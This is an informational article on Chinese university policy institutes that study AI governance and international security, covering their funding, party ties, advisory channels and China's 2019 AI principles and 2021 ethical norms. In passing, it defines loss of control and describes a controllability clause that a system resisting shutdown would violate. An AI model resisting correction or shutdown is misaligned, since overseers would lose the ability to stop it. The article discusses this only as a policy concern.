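# Chinese University Institutes for AI Governance and International Security

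## The institutes and the terms used here

Several Chinese universities run policy institutes that study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on international security. Their researchers publish articles and reports, advise officials, and meet foreign counterparts in unofficial talks. The two best known belong to Tsinghua University in Beijing: the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which works on rules for AI across borders, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which works on foreign policy and military affairs. Peking University, also in Beijing, has three bodies with a stake in the subject. Shanghai has two at Fudan University, one at Tongji University, and a foreign-policy institute that belongs to the city. (Chinese names here put the surname first.)

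Most of the nine institutes were founded for other purposes and took up AI later. The Shanghai city institute, founded in 1960, first focused on diplomacy, and the older of the two Fudan bodies, founded in 1993, first focused on China's economic and social development. Only I-AIIG and a Fudan centre that opened in 2025 had AI governance as their purpose from the start. Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020, according to I-AIIG's *Overview*.

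### What a university policy institute is

A university policy institute in China is a unit inside a public university. It has a core of professors, most of whom also teach in an ordinary department, along with postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. CISS, for example, lists fifteen resident researchers, seven of them postdoctoral or doctoral fellows. Some institutes, such as I-AIIG, are directly under the university, and others are part of a school. Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS, PKU; a London institute has the same initials) belongs to the School of International Studies, which runs 18 research institutions, according to the school's *Introduction* (2025).

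The professors hold university posts, and additional money for research comes from several sources. IISS at PKU lists grants from the National Social Science Fund and the Ministry of Education, and reports that government departments, companies and public institutions commission work from it (*About IISS*). I-AIIG's Chinese site groups its projects as government, company and self-directed. Shanghai's municipal government financially backs Fudan's new Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG). Alibaba Cloud co-organised the centre's forum in July 2026, according to CGAIG's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026).

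Foundations also fund the institutes' work. The institute's president thanked the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF) in IISS, PKU's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) for supporting research and foreign exchanges at Peking University. CUSEF also supported a CISS forum in March 2025, according to its *Events and News*. Foundation grants do not necessarily come from outside the official system, though. Tung Chee-hwa, who led CUSEF at the time of the 2019 report, was also a vice chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body under the party's leadership. The institutes name these backers but not the amounts they gave, so the relative importance of ministry contracts and foundation grants is largely guesswork.

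Institute heads are appointed through the Communist Party. China's Higher Education Law places the president of a public university under the leadership of the university's party committee, the party's governing body on campus, and lets that committee choose the heads of the university's internal units. Institute heads are often well connected. Jin Li, the director of CGAIG, is also the president of Fudan. Jia Qingguo, who directs Peking University's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding (iGCU), sits on the standing committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, according to iGCU's *Leadership and Staff*. Da Wei, the director of CISS, spent more than two decades at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research body, before he came to Tsinghua, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Da Wei*.

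Peking University invited Dai Bingguo, a former state councillor, to be honorary president of IISS, PKU, according to the institute's *2024 Annual Report*. The advisory board of iGCU has 30 former and serving leaders of state or ministerial rank.

Party officials also help run an institute once it has a head. CISS has a management committee of five people, none of them on its research staff. The chair is Xiang Botao, deputy secretary of Tsinghua's party committee, and the other members include the party secretary of the School of Social Sciences and the secretary-general of the university's education foundation. Schools also pair an academic head with a party secretary. At Peking University's School of International Studies, these are the dean, Tang Shiqi, and Kang Tao, who both attended the ceremony described in the school's report, *School of International Studies Launches Preparations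 for 30th Anniversary Celebrations* (2026).

A seat on a management committee presumably gives party officials a say over appointments, plans and money. That is not the same as editorial control, and a staff list doesn't show how closely anyone reads an article before it is published.

A ministry's research arm is formally different from a university institute. The Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, for example, exists to serve the police ministry it belongs to, whereas a university institute has students to teach and can look for other sponsors. In practice the two kinds overlap, most clearly at Tongji University. Its research base on the international governance of cyberspace is one of ten such bases in the country, and its full title includes both the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Education. Tongji University's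 *Tongji Base for Research on International Governance of Cyberspace* (2021) describes large projects that the Cyberspace Administration commissioned and regular newsletters that the base sends it. The base is staffed like a university institute, with a Tongji dean as director, and it trains doctoral students, but its workload resembles that of a ministry contractor.

IISS, PKU says it advises the foreign ministry, two of the party's foreign-affairs organs, and two army research and teaching institutions, among others. This claim comes from the institute's own promotional text, which gives no information on how often those bodies ask for advice or whether they follow it.

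The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) is closer to government than any of the university bodies. SIIS's *Introduction* describes it as a government-affiliated think tank with foreign-ministry accreditation, and mentions a centre it runs jointly with the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The city funds SIIS, and SIIS's *上海市2026年市级部门预算* (2026), a budget document for the city's departments, classes it as a fully state-funded public institution whose duties include advising the central government and Shanghai.

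The budget papers also show what officials expect in return for funding. SIIS's *2026年度项目绩效目标汇总表*, a table of performance targets for 2026, assigns 1.55 million yuan to one line of research projects and sets a target of at least 14 reports, or about 110,000 yuan each if only 14 are produced. At least 90% of the results are to pass review, and at least 90% are to receive favourable comment. The stated purpose of the money goes well beyond disinterested research and includes helping to form and publicise China's diplomatic thinking.

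Private think tanks in the Western sense are hard to find in this field. The China Development Institute is a partial exception, since it is outside both the ministries and the universities. Its own board governs it and nominated its president, and it has more than 190 full-time staff. But 116 officials, economists and entrepreneurs founded it in 1989 with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, and government representatives still sit on the board, according to the China Development Institute's *About Us*. Chinese think tanks are therefore better distinguished by how close they are to the party-state than by whether they are public or private. Here, "party-state" means the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, treated as a single decision-making system. University institutes are within this system, but slightly further from its center than SIIS or a ministry's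 own researchers.

### The main institutes

The founding dates in the table come from the institutes themselves. CISS gives its date in *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026), and the Fudan Development Institute (FDDI), which manages Fudan's cluster of think tanks and houses the secretariat of CGAIG, gives its own in a pamphlet. The information on FDDI's field and foreign networks comes from its *Introduction*. *Resident Fellows* (IISS, PKU) lists Yu Tiejun as the institute's current president, and *Leadership* (SIIS) lists Chen Dongxiao as president of SIIS.

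| Institute | Founded | Head | Field | Main foreign partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-AIIG, Tsinghua | April 2020 | Xue Lan | International governance of AI | Technical University of Munich, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, UN Development Programme, International Telecommunication Union |
| CISS, Tsinghua | 7 November 2018 | Da Wei | International security and strategy | Brookings Institution (United States) |
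| School of International Studies, Peking University | 1996, by merger | Tang Shiqi | Diplomacy, security, world politics; AI and international relations among newer topics | Waseda, University of Tokyo, London School of Economics, Sciences Po |
| IISS, PKU | October 2013; a centre from May 2007 | Yu Tiejun | World politics, security, global strategy | None named |
| iGCU, Peking University | October 2011; present name since January 2020 | Jia Qingguo | China's relations with the United States and other regions | Brookings Institution (a 2014 dialogue) |
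| FDDI, Fudan | February 1993; relaunched October 2011 | None named | China's development; management of Fudan's think tanks | Fudan–Latin America University Consortium, BRICS Universities League |
| CGAIG, Fudan | 26 July 2025 | Jin Li | AI governance and training for developing countries | UN-supported Global AI Capacity Development Network |
| Tongji University, cyberspace base | July 2018 | Men Honghua | Cyberspace governance and security | None named |
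| SIIS (city-run, not a university) | 1960 | Chen Dongxiao | International politics, economics and security | T20 and Council of Councils, two think-tank networks |

"None named" means only that the institute's general profile lists no partners. IISS, PKU, for example, reports steady cooperation with think tanks abroad but does not list them. The partnerships also differ in kind. Those of the School of International Studies are mostly joint degrees, while CISS and Brookings hold a standing series of talks on AI and security. I-AIIG tends to work with the United Nations. Since April 2026 it has hosted a United Nations University hub for ethical and responsible AI, announced in *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026).

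The nine rows overstate the size of the field because many of the same people appear in several of them. Wang Jisi was president of IISS, PKU from 2013 to 2022, according to CISS's *Wang Jisi* (2020). He and Xue Lan of I-AIIG both sit on CISS's academic committee. CISS's June 2026 essay collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has five authors, one of whom teaches at Tongji and another at Peking University. When two institutes agree, their views may therefore come from the same circle of colleagues.

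Six people from this circle matter most for what follows:

- Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy, heads I-AIIG and Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, and is a counsellor to the State Council according to Schwarzman College's *Lan Xue*.
- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was the founding chair of CISS; On Think Tanks' *Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Tsinghua University* has her as its leader in 2021 and Da Wei in 2023.
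- Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS and vice dean of I-AIIG, which makes her the main link between the two Tsinghua institutes, and she also directs the university's international office.
- Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, holds posts in all three of its bodies in the table, as China-US Focus' *Commentaries by Qi Haotian* shows.
- Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at FDDI and research fellow at CGAIG, works on emerging technologies and international security and belongs to China's arms control association, according to the European Leadership Network's *Tianjiao Jiang*.
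- Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, is a professor at Tongji and a non-resident fellow at CISS, and worked earlier at SIIS; CISS's *LU Chuanying* gives both his present and his former posts.

### Terms

Terminology is a practical problem in this field. Xiao and colleagues mention in their introduction that CISS and Brookings have issued three reports on AI terminology alone during their talks.

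In diplomacy, Track I means official talks between governments, such as the meeting on AI that China and the United States held in Geneva in May 2024. Track II means unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and retired officers, who can try out ideas without committing their states to them. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, sees Track II as a supplement that keeps communication going and can help prepare for official talks. The Chinese institutes are close to the party-state, so their participants may not be independent of the government even though what they say in these talks is unofficial.

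Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because models improve, a system that counted as frontier AI in a 2023 paper would not count today.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, either from people misusing AI or from AI escaping human control. As an example of misuse, Xiao Qian writes in the 2026 collection that AI could lower the technical barriers to biological weapons until small groups, or even individuals, could approach what only advanced state laboratories could once do.

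Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Sun lists it, along with the difficulty of interpreting what large models do, among the technical risks that China and the United States share.

The last term, the Chinese word *anquan*, covers both "safety", meaning that a system does no harm by accident, and "security", meaning that nobody attacks it or turns it into a weapon. The word is translated as "Security" in the English name of CISS and as "Safety" in that of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Translators of Chinese texts on AI have to choose between the two, and their choice can make the same sentence read like a warning about runaway models or a remark on national defence.

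## How universities advise the party-state

Scholars at Chinese universities advise officials by writing short confidential memos, doing research that ministries pay for, sitting on expert committees and occasionally lecturing the country's top leaders. These channels existed before AI became a policy issue. The party had widened them in the 2010s, in a campaign to make think tanks more useful to it and easier to direct, and Xue Lan and his colleagues then used them to advise on AI.

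### The think-tank campaign

China's earliest foreign affairs institutes were few, and they were inside ministries and departments of the party's Central Committee rather than at universities, much like their Soviet counterparts, according to *International Relations Think Tanks*, a journal article on their history. Hundreds of university centres appeared from the mid-1990s, according to *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a 2024 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China. By 2022 a national directory listed 1,928 active think tanks.

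For universities, the campaign began with a written instruction from Xi Jinping about strengthening think tanks. Such an instruction (*pishi*) is a comment that a leader adds to a document. In February 2014, the Ministry of Education cited it as one of the grounds for its *中国特色新型高校智库建设推进计划* (2014), a plan for think tanks at universities. The ministry gave these think tanks five functions: strategic research, policy advice, training, guiding public opinion and public diplomacy. It reasoned that universities were strong in basic research, covered many disciplines and had wide contacts abroad. It also wanted scholars to use their academic standing to answer questions on contentious public issues.

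In January 2015, the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the main document, *Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of New Types of Think Tanks* (English translation by DigiChina, 2015). Its stated aim, given in the opening, was a complete system of policy consultation. *新亮点 新态势 新思考* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2016), a review of the year for the newspaper Guangming Daily, calls it the first programmatic document on think tanks since the founding of the People's Republic.

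In *关于加强中国特色新型智库建设的意见*, the two offices give three reasons for the campaign: the problems of reform had become too complex to handle without expert support, think tanks are part of any modern system of government, and they are a source of soft power that can improve China's image abroad. The official definition describes a new-type think tank as a non-profit body whose purpose is to serve decision-making by the party and the government, and does not include the public as a client.

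One day before the *Opinions* invited universities to advise, the authorities announced a separate document on propaganda and ideology in higher education. Its full text was not public at the time, but according to the translator's note to DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Further Strengthening and Improving Propaganda and Ideology Work* (2015), it was one of a series of measures to impose stricter political discipline on academia.

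On 9 November 2015 the party's leading group on reform approved a pilot scheme for "national high-end think tanks", which would start with institutions that had a good record and a clear speciality. Li Wei (2015), who headed the State Council's research centre, described the meeting that opened the pilot on 1 December. He expected the chosen institutions to lead the others in advisory research and in guiding public opinion. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2015), who covered the launch for Guangming Daily, presented Peking University's National School of Development, a group of well-known economists, as a model of what a strong team could do.

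The Central Committee aimed for 50 to 100 such institutions. MERICS counts 29, all of them official think tanks, public universities or institutes attached to universities. The designation gives an institution a formal link to the Central Publicity Department, the party's propaganda arm, through which it can pass work up to the top leadership.

### Memos and written instructions

The most valued route is the internal reference (*neican*), a restricted memo written for officials. A scholar condenses an argument into a few pages, and the institute or its university sends the memo upward. A leader who reads it and finds it interesting may write a comment on it. The comment can be an order to a ministry, general guidance or a decision on the proposal itself, but often it presumably shows only that the leader read the memo with approval.

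Officials also use the same system to commission paid work from think tanks, according to MERICS. A leader might want a study of urban transport, material for a speech, or background for a meeting with a foreign visitor. Much of this is staff work, and a scholar who does it well becomes useful to an office without changing anyone's mind about policy.

The MERICS study gives the example of Hu Angang, an economist who directed Tsinghua's Institute for Contemporary China Studies. Hu explained major United Nations and World Bank reports to the leadership and interpreted what they meant for China. Li Keqiang, then premier, reportedly marked some of his work with approval. This is about the best evidence outsiders have of how the channel works, and it is still second-hand. Li's *pishi* shows that he found Hu's points worth noting, but not that he would have acted differently without them.

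Written instructions have also become a way of ranking scholars. They give officials another measure of which universities and think tanks are relevant, so institutions compete for leaders' attention. SIIS, the Shanghai city institute, has a similar incentive because its budget targets include favourable comment on its research. Such incentives probably favour memos on subjects that leaders already care about. A warning about a risk that nobody in office has heard of is less likely to benefit its author, even if it would be more valuable to the country.

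Because memos stay restricted, outsiders mostly rely on what the same people say in public. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, a speech he revised for translation, Xue (2026) argued that AI's usefulness now depends less on better models than on the institutions around them. He compared today's language models to early car engines, which needed roads, driving licences and insurance before cars could change society. For AI, he named equivalents such as rules on who is liable when a system fails, auditing and certification, and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). A memo by Xue might make the same case more bluntly or set different priorities, but readers can't tell from the speech.

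### Commissioned research

Party and state bodies also buy research directly. For 2024, IISS, PKU named four of the bodies that had commissioned studies from it: the foreign ministry, the party's International Department, the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, and the office that serves the National Security Commission, the party's top body for security policy. In its account of 2025, the institute mentioned only "relevant government departments" and said that the authorities had recognized its work.

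Fudan's Institute of International Studies (IIS), which is separate from the two Fudan institutes described earlier, reports in *Key Cooperative Research Institute for Policy Studies* that its experts have taken on 73 government projects since 2012. National bodies assigned 38 of them, ministries 22 and the Shanghai government 13. If the count runs to 2025, that is between five and six projects a year. The foreign ministry has also made IIS a "key cooperative" institute for policy research for 2025 to 2027. These figures are decent evidence that officials want the work, but they don't show what happened to it afterwards. The count also covers every subject the institute studies, so AI's share could be very small.

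CISS at Tsinghua has a different mix of sponsors. It runs mainly on donations, according to its donor appeal, *Support Us*, and invites all sectors of society to commission research. Supporters can receive advice and training in international strategy, attend some of the centre's seminars, or have a room named after them. Donations may give CISS some freedom to choose its own questions, but it still describes its mission as serving China's foreign policy and national security. In its 2026 report on external risks, the centre says it aims to offer reference and advice for decisions and to explain Chinese ideas and policies abroad.

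In a commissioned study, unlike an unsolicited memo, the official chooses the question. A ministry that asks how to respond to American chip controls will get options for responding, but it is unlikely to get an argument that it should worry about something else. The scholar can still influence the answer and, over several years, perhaps the questions the ministry asks.

### Committees, counsellors and lectures

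Scholars are more directly involved in writing policy when they sit on an expert committee than when they submit a memo. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, whose members have drafted principles and ethical norms for the science ministry. The ministry still decides what to publish and whether to give it any force.

Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, as a counsellor, but the post does not make him a member of the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), describes him as an important external adviser to the cabinet. His title is evidence that he has access, but no biography could establish how often ministers take his advice.

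The most prestigious channel is a lecture to the Politburo, the party's roughly two dozen top leaders, who hold regular study sessions with invited experts. Two of these sessions have been about AI. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the first, in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second, in April 2025. Both are computer scientists rather than scholars of governance or security, and neither was drawn from a university policy institute.

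A lecture is also weak evidence of a professor's influence, because officials choose the speaker and decide on the subject beforehand.

### Two careers

A few people hold roles in several of these formally separate channels at once. Xue is the clearest example of an academic who accumulated official roles. Between 2000 and 2018 he rose from associate dean to dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management. Besides his two institutes at Tsinghua, he directs the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy and sits on the standing committee of the China Association for Science and Technology, according to his biography on the website of the journal Risk Sciences, where he is an advisory board member.

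He holds nearly as many foreign roles. He is a non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and a member of the United Nations committee of experts on public administration. About 80% of the students in the master's programme he leads come from outside China. In May 2026 he joined a Capitol Hill discussion of advanced AI at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders.

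Xue's combination of roles matters because he can hear an argument about AI risk at a meeting with foreign scientists, develop it with colleagues at his institute and raise it in a committee that writes for a ministry. Singer and colleagues describe academics in general as main channels for policy ideas in China's system, because they supply technical knowledge and information about what other countries are doing. They also caution that research priorities tend to stay in line with national ones, because university presidents are generally party officials.

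Fu Ying moved from government to university. She was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of the foreign ministry before she founded CISS. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable. In February 2025 she announced CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, in Paris and in the South China Morning Post, although the association's website did not list her name at the time.

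Her formal position is also unclear at CISS. An October 2026 CISS notice about a conference in Iceland calls her the centre's director, but the staff list gives that post to Da Wei. The title in the notice may be a mistake or a courtesy. Either way, her influence comes from her years in the ministry and the people she knows there, most of which can't be seen from a list of her current posts. She knows how officials read a paper and what they can use, which Xue had to learn as an outsider. She may also be less inclined to press an argument that her former colleagues could not accept.

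### From draft to rule

Scholars sometimes draft laws themselves. In August 2023 a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, published a model AI law, and in March 2024 a group of legal scholars from several institutions published their own draft. Neither has legal force. Such drafts give legislators wording they can borrow, and to write one, scholars have to settle questions they could leave vague in an essay, such as who pays when an AI system causes harm.

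China's regulation of generative AI is the best-known case in which academics may have influenced a binding rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a strict draft for comment in April 2023. The draft required, among other things, that AI-generated content be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee.

The final text of July 2023 was looser. Providers now had to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. The rules did not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that developed such systems without offering them to the public in China. Singer and colleagues note that the regulators also called for equal emphasis on development and safety. Providers still had to assess the security of their systems, mainly to keep out politically sensitive content.

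Singer and colleagues attribute the softer text to the leadership's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns, and they do not tie it to any particular scholar. Academics may have had some influence, since they had a chance to comment, the changes addressed obvious practical objections, and the exemption for research helped their own universities. But companies had the same objections and more money at stake.

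Showing that academics caused the revisions would require a dated comment or memo that proposed a specific change, and evidence that the drafters used it, such as a written instruction or an account by someone present at the drafting. A resemblance between a professor's article and the final wording would not be enough, since the professor and the regulator could both have taken the point from industry. Without such documents, the case shows that Chinese regulators revise their drafts, but not whose advice they follow when they do.

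Xue can be tied much more firmly to the 2021 ethical norms, because he chaired the committee that published them. However, those norms state principles for people who build and use AI, and a government can accept such principles much more easily than a rule that costs companies money.

### Attempts to measure influence

Chinese researchers have tried to quantify the standing of think tanks. Tsinghua University's *中国智库大数据报告（2016）* (2016) ranks them by combining three social media indices, which measure the influence of think tanks' own WeChat accounts, the influence of their experts on the microblogging site Weibo, and how often WeChat articles cite the institutions. The second edition, *2017 清华大学智库大数据报告* (2017), improved the search methods and added a ranking of think tanks worldwide by their presence on Twitter and Facebook.

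This is a sensible way to measure public attention, but it cannot measure private advice. A restricted memo that influenced the premier would add nothing to its author's score, and a popular Weibo account would score very well even if nobody in government read it. The team conceded in the 2017 edition that the ways think tanks influence government and society still needed study.

Foreign researchers have mostly relied on interviews and documents. The MERICS study examines four organisations of different types, from the State Council's research centre to a private think tank that specialises in foreign contacts. It concludes that bodies inside the government have the most direct influence on decisions and private ones the least. University institutes fall in between, with more freedom to choose their work than government bodies but closer supervision than private think tanks. At Renmin University,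 for instance, the party committee probably has little effect on the Chongyang Institute's daily research, but it can veto activities and start disciplinary proceedings.

Singer and colleagues studied a narrower subject, the founding of CnAISDA, in more depth. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Their account is strong on who promoted the idea and when, but weaker on why leaders agreed, because people who campaign for something are inclined to believe that their campaign worked.

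### Shaping policy or justifying it

The same events can support the view that scholars shape policy or the view that they justify decisions already made, so choosing between the two is a matter of judgement.

One argument that Chinese scientists and policy scholars influence the leadership is that they warned about catastrophic risks from AI before leaders spoke of them in public. In July 2024 the Central Committee adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that the circle around CnAISDA may be affecting how leaders think. Their claim is appropriately cautious, and the official language does resemble what those scholars had been asking for.

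The resemblance is weaker on a close reading of the 2024 decision. The official explanation mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, which people can worry about without believing that AI could escape human control. But an official from Jiangsu province, writing about the same goal in the People's Daily, called for research on frontier safety and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. Officials seem to have interpreted the same sentence differently, so scholars who worry about catastrophe can't assume that it wholly reflects their concerns.

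There is also direct evidence that institutes carry out decisions made elsewhere. The annual report (*年报*) for 2023 from Peking University's IISS describes a conference the institute held with a Washington think tank on restoring academic exchange between China and the United States. The institute presents the conference as a response to the party leadership's call for more contact between the two societies, though its scholars may well have wanted to hold it anyway.

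At a seminar in Beijing in October 2023, prominent scholars complained about the restrictive approvals they need for travel and contact with foreigners, and about pressure to repeat official messages, which makes them less persuasive abroad. MERICS adds that think tanks outside the government have to promote more of Beijing's messages with less access to decision-makers. If that is right, the campaign of the 2010s expanded think tanks' role in justifying policy faster than their role in shaping it.

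Still, MERICS rejects the idea that these scholars merely carry out the party's will, and finds that hundreds of smaller think tanks working on technical or narrow questions remain relatively free. AI governance is partly technical. Few senior officials know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so they need advice from experts, who then have some say over what the tests will be.

Academics probably have more influence over the content of a policy than over its priority. Once leaders decide to regulate AI, scholars can supply the categories, the foreign comparisons and sometimes the wording. The leadership decides whether safety outranks growth and, judging by the generative AI rules, gave the economy heavy weight. Singer and colleagues similarly think that CnAISDA's founders appear sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, while the government probably backed them mainly to secure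 a place in international talks.

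## Principles, ethical norms and agile governance from 2017

Scholars could advise on AI because the government had already made it a national priority. In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to catch up with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead in some technologies by 2025, and be among the leading countries overall by 2030 as a major centre of AI innovation. Fu Ying summarised the plan this way in November 2019, at a panel in Beijing with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt. She thought American fears rested partly on misreading the 2030 target, since China wanted to be one of the world's main centres, not the only one.

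In Paris, Fu recalled that the plan had also called for AI to be safe, controllable and sustainable, according to CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). In a 2024 speech translated by Geopolitechs (2024), Xue Lan noted that the plan had called for an effective system of governance, and that China sped up its work on one after 2020.

### The principles of 2019

The science ministry, which led the plan, set up an expert committee on AI governance in February 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019) describes the committee's link to the ministry. The committee, chaired by Xue, published eight principles on 17 June 2019: harmony with human values, fairness, inclusive sharing of benefits, privacy, safety and control, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives them in full.

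Some of the principles are more specific than their titles. Under inclusive sharing, the committee asked developers to avoid data and platform monopolies. Under safety and control, it wanted AI systems to become more transparent and gradually open to audit and supervision. DigiChina's translators rendered the title of that principle as "Secure/safe and controllable" to keep both senses of *anquan*.

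Three weeks earlier, another group had released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was their lead drafter and also one of the main drafters of the committee's text, which probably explains why the two end so similarly. Both call for continuous research on future risks and for AI that always benefits society. But the Beijing text mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, while the committee's refers only to "increasingly advanced AI". The national version did not commit anyone to a view on whether such systems were coming, and it was perhaps easier for a ministry to publish.

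AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a database of AI policies, calls the eight principles "aspirational". According to Fu, however, the government planned to set up 20 pilot zones by 2023 to test the principles and collect feedback, and AI research and development projects would have to follow them. The government also encouraged companies to write their own standards. A research team that wanted state support therefore had some reason to take the principles seriously, even though no court could enforce them.

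### Fu Ying's parallel effort

The principles that Fu's group proposed in 2019 overlapped with the committee's on the central point, that AI should be safe and controllable. Fu also promoted the committee's work at a forum that CISS organised in July 2019, citing its principles and the Beijing ones as evidence that China was leading in this field.

Fu was mainly concerned with agreement between countries. The committee's principle on open collaboration favours a broad international consensus, but with "full respect" for each country's own principles and practices. In November she went a little further, saying that countries needed compatible ethical norms and industry rules, and that China's efforts had to connect with those of other countries, particularly the United States. CISS followed this up in February 2020 with its first research report, *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will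 Impact International Relations*, on how AI would affect the international order and its norms.

At the July forum, Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, argued that AI could still do only narrow tasks and that it was too early to make policies and norms. Xue remembers the same attitude among technical experts in 2020, and says it changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### The Ethical Norms of 2021

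Xue's committee published its second text, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, on 25 September 2021. The norms begin with six basic requirements for everyone: human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, accountability, and better education in ethics. Unlike the principles, which address everyone at once, they then set 18 specific requirements for four separate activities: managing AI (which includes making policy), research and development, supply, and use.

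The clause on controllability is the strongest in the document. It gives people the right to accept or refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction or stop an AI system at any time, which are the rights of a customer or an operator. In CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the clause ends with "Ensure that AI is always under human control." A system that resisted being switched off would violate the clause, but the committee did not describe how developers should test for that.

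CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the norms include no means of enforcement and no penalties. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought the controllability requirements would be extremely burdensome for companies, which would be true if they were enforced. Another clause is that people should neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks. This is sensible advice, but compliance would be hard to check.

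Firmer ethics rules came later, from ministries. In 2023 the science ministry required certain organisations to establish ethics review committees, according to ISDP (2026), a Stockholm policy institute. A later draft specific to AI proposed reviewing work that might endanger health, human dignity, the environment or public order. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* lists universities, hospitals and companies among the bodies the draft would cover. The industry ministry and other departments issued trial measures on 2 April 2026, and the blog post *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) includes a machine translation.

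Nearly seven years passed between the first principles and a review procedure for AI, and the procedure is still a trial. In the meantime, general laws constrained companies more. *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*, a CISS article by Zhu and Chen, places the principles and norms alongside the binding E-commerce Law, Civil Code and Personal Information Protection Law.

Xue also now seems to want more than principles. In his 2026 speech on AI's social application, he argued that values such as fairness and transparency should become measurable and enforceable technical requirements rather than remain slogans.

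### I-AIIG's programme

Ten months after the 2019 principles came out, the approval of I-AIIG gave Xue a base for international work on AI governance. The institute's main regular event is the annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which brings together scholars, officials, companies and international organisations. The University of Melbourne co-hosted the forum in November 2025. I-AIIG also holds smaller events, such as one at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 that drew more than 300 people, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

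Much of the institute's early output recorded these meetings. I-AIIG's *Research Reports* lists reports on the forums of 2021, 2022 and 2023, a white paper from another dialogue, and a 2021 study of how China used AI against Covid-19. More recent reports are about making AI governance measurable and sharing computing infrastructure between countries.

I-AIIG's academic papers focus less on diplomacy. In one featured on its website, researchers study why some governments adopt AI faster than others. They treat adoption as a matter of degree and look for the causes of the gap with explainable AI, a set of techniques that reveal which inputs most affect a model's prediction. These techniques can show which national characteristics best predict how far a government has adopted AI, but those characteristics don't necessarily cause adoption.

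Another I-AIIG paper found that people contacted the government less when it automated its replies, and that systems that learn from data reduced contact more than systems that follow fixed rules. Xue's theory of regulation depends on officials hearing about problems quickly, so a government that automates its replies may lose some of the complaints that would have led it to revise a rule.

### How agile governance works

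Agile governance is Xue's approach to regulating a technology that changes faster than the law. Officials stay in contact with industry, make light rules and revise them often. The 2019 principle of that name is much vaguer. Its goals are better management mechanisms, governance throughout a product's life, and research on future risks, but it doesn't specify how officials should make rules or what companies should contribute.

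Xue explained the idea at length to Kuo, in *Agile Governance*, a podcast interview from Dalian in June 2026. He started from the lag between technology and rules, which scholars call the pacing problem. Other technologies have it too, but Xue considers AI unique, because new frontier models now arrive within months or even weeks and because AI affects almost every part of life. (Biotechnology, by contrast, matters a great deal in certain sectors and little in others.)

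Xue said that ordinary rule-making takes so long that whatever officials set out to regulate has changed by the time they finish. They study the problem thoroughly, review all the evidence, draft comprehensive rules, consult experts and stakeholders, and complete the legal procedure. Fu had made nearly the same argument in 2019, saying that legislators traditionally wait for society to reach a consensus, but AI needs governing as soon as people start to use it.

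Xue's first remedy is a change of mindset. Regulators have to accept that they "can't be comprehensive" or accurate about everything, and they have to move fast. When Kuo asked how this differed from deregulation, Xue answered that the aim was still to govern, but with quicker methods borrowed from fields such as industry.

The second remedy is for regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies. Xue calls the old relationship a game of cat and mouse, in which companies evade the rules and officials try to catch them. In 2024 he gave a practical reason for ending it. Companies may not know what worries the regulator, and officials may not understand the risks of a new product, so each can learn from talking to the other.

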